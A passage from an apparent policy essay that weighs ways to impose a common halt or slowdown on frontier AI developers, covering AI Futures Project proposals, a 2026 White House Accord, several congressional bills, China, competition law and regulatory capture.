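The AI Futures Project had already suggested four ways for the US government to bind every American developer:

1. Pause improvements to frontier models, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
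2. Require at least 70 percent of computing power to go to customers and 25 percent to safety research, with the results and most of the code published.
3. Allow AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the risk that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors.

Auditors could check the first two mostly from computing records. The second also avoids arguments about which research counts as safety research, because a company that did capability research with the 25 percent would have to share it with its rivals. Nine months is at least three times Amodei's initial wait.

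The fourth option would let a developer move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, but it depends heavily on judgment. A shared limit could also be far too loose. The proposal's example is an existential risk of 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold enormously high, but offers it because it thinks the risk without regulation is even higher.

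### What the White House Accord binds developers to

Altman wrote in November that developers had agreed under the "White House Accords" to establish safety standards, and that a discussion of perplexity could help. He was referring to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, alongside the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA.

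Each company agreed to four things:

- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The signers also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as saying that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

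The Accord isn't an if-then commitment, because it sets no threshold at which a company must halt or hold back a model. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the Accord gives them no penalties to impose.

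The Accord could still be useful. If the six companies all give their auditors access to the same kinds of records, they will have some of the verification that a shared halt needs. Their meetings are also an obvious place to agree on a trigger. But Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed it, and no foreign developer has either.

### Bills that would bind everyone

A law could apply the same trigger to all American developers, as well as to foreign ones that sell their models in the United States. Congress hadn't passed one by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but they differ in how much they would fix in advance:

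- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to a common trigger. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Release is a clear event, but this requirement wouldn't stop a developer from training the model or using it internally.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could become a common limit on development. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
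- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Developers would share a regulator, but the bill itself wouldn't give them a shared threshold.

A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development in the meantime. The bill would impose the same trigger on every developer, but it probably has the least chance of passing.

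### China

The most common objection to binding American developers is that Chinese developers would carry on. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American ones, and a slowdown would leave them weaker models and less advanced methods to copy or steal. This is plausible, but the American lead would still shrink, only more slowly, so the argument supports a delay of months better than a delay of years.

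How much rivals' behavior matters depends on how long safety work will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so the United States can't do it without China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If Amodei is right that a year or two of careful work could greatly reduce the risk, a domestic rule could achieve much more by itself.

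Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. China's hostility is easy to understand, since Amodei combined his offer of cooperation with tighter controls on the chips China can buy. An assurance contract would have to offer China something for signing, such as looser chip controls once inspectors confirmed that it had stopped.

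### Competition law

Companies that agree to delay their products together may break the law even if their motive is safety. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an assurance contract among the five largest developers would closely resemble such an agreement. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

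Anthropic's Appendix A may have a legal advantage because Anthropic decides how to respond to its rivals without needing an agreement with them. Publishing a perplexity score is probably also easier to defend legally than a joint promise to stop at a certain score. But the legally safest methods also leave developers waiting for each other to halt. A law that required a halt, or explicitly allowed developers to agree on one, would solve this problem.

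### Regulators' mistakes and capture

How well a common rule works depends on who sets it. The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press risk assessors to find their models safe, and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. It considers limits on computing power harder to abuse, because they would apply to every frontier company equally.

Companies could also shape the rules to keep out competitors. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the six companies behind the Accord already have the safety teams and board committees the Accord describes. If Congress made the Accord law, smaller developers would have to pay to set up their own. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar accusation about the companies' safety campaign. The risk is real, but it is a better argument against rules about how companies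 organise themselves than against a capability threshold. A limit on perplexity would restrict OpenAI long before it affected a small company, and Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers.

A shared regulator's mistakes affect every developer. Dangerous releases may become rarer, but, as with breaches that share a single cause, several developers will make them at once. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by also keeping each developer's own commitment in force, so that a developer must hold a model back if either the regulator or the developer's outside evaluator finds that it is over the threshold. If each misses 10 percent of dangerous models, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 percent.
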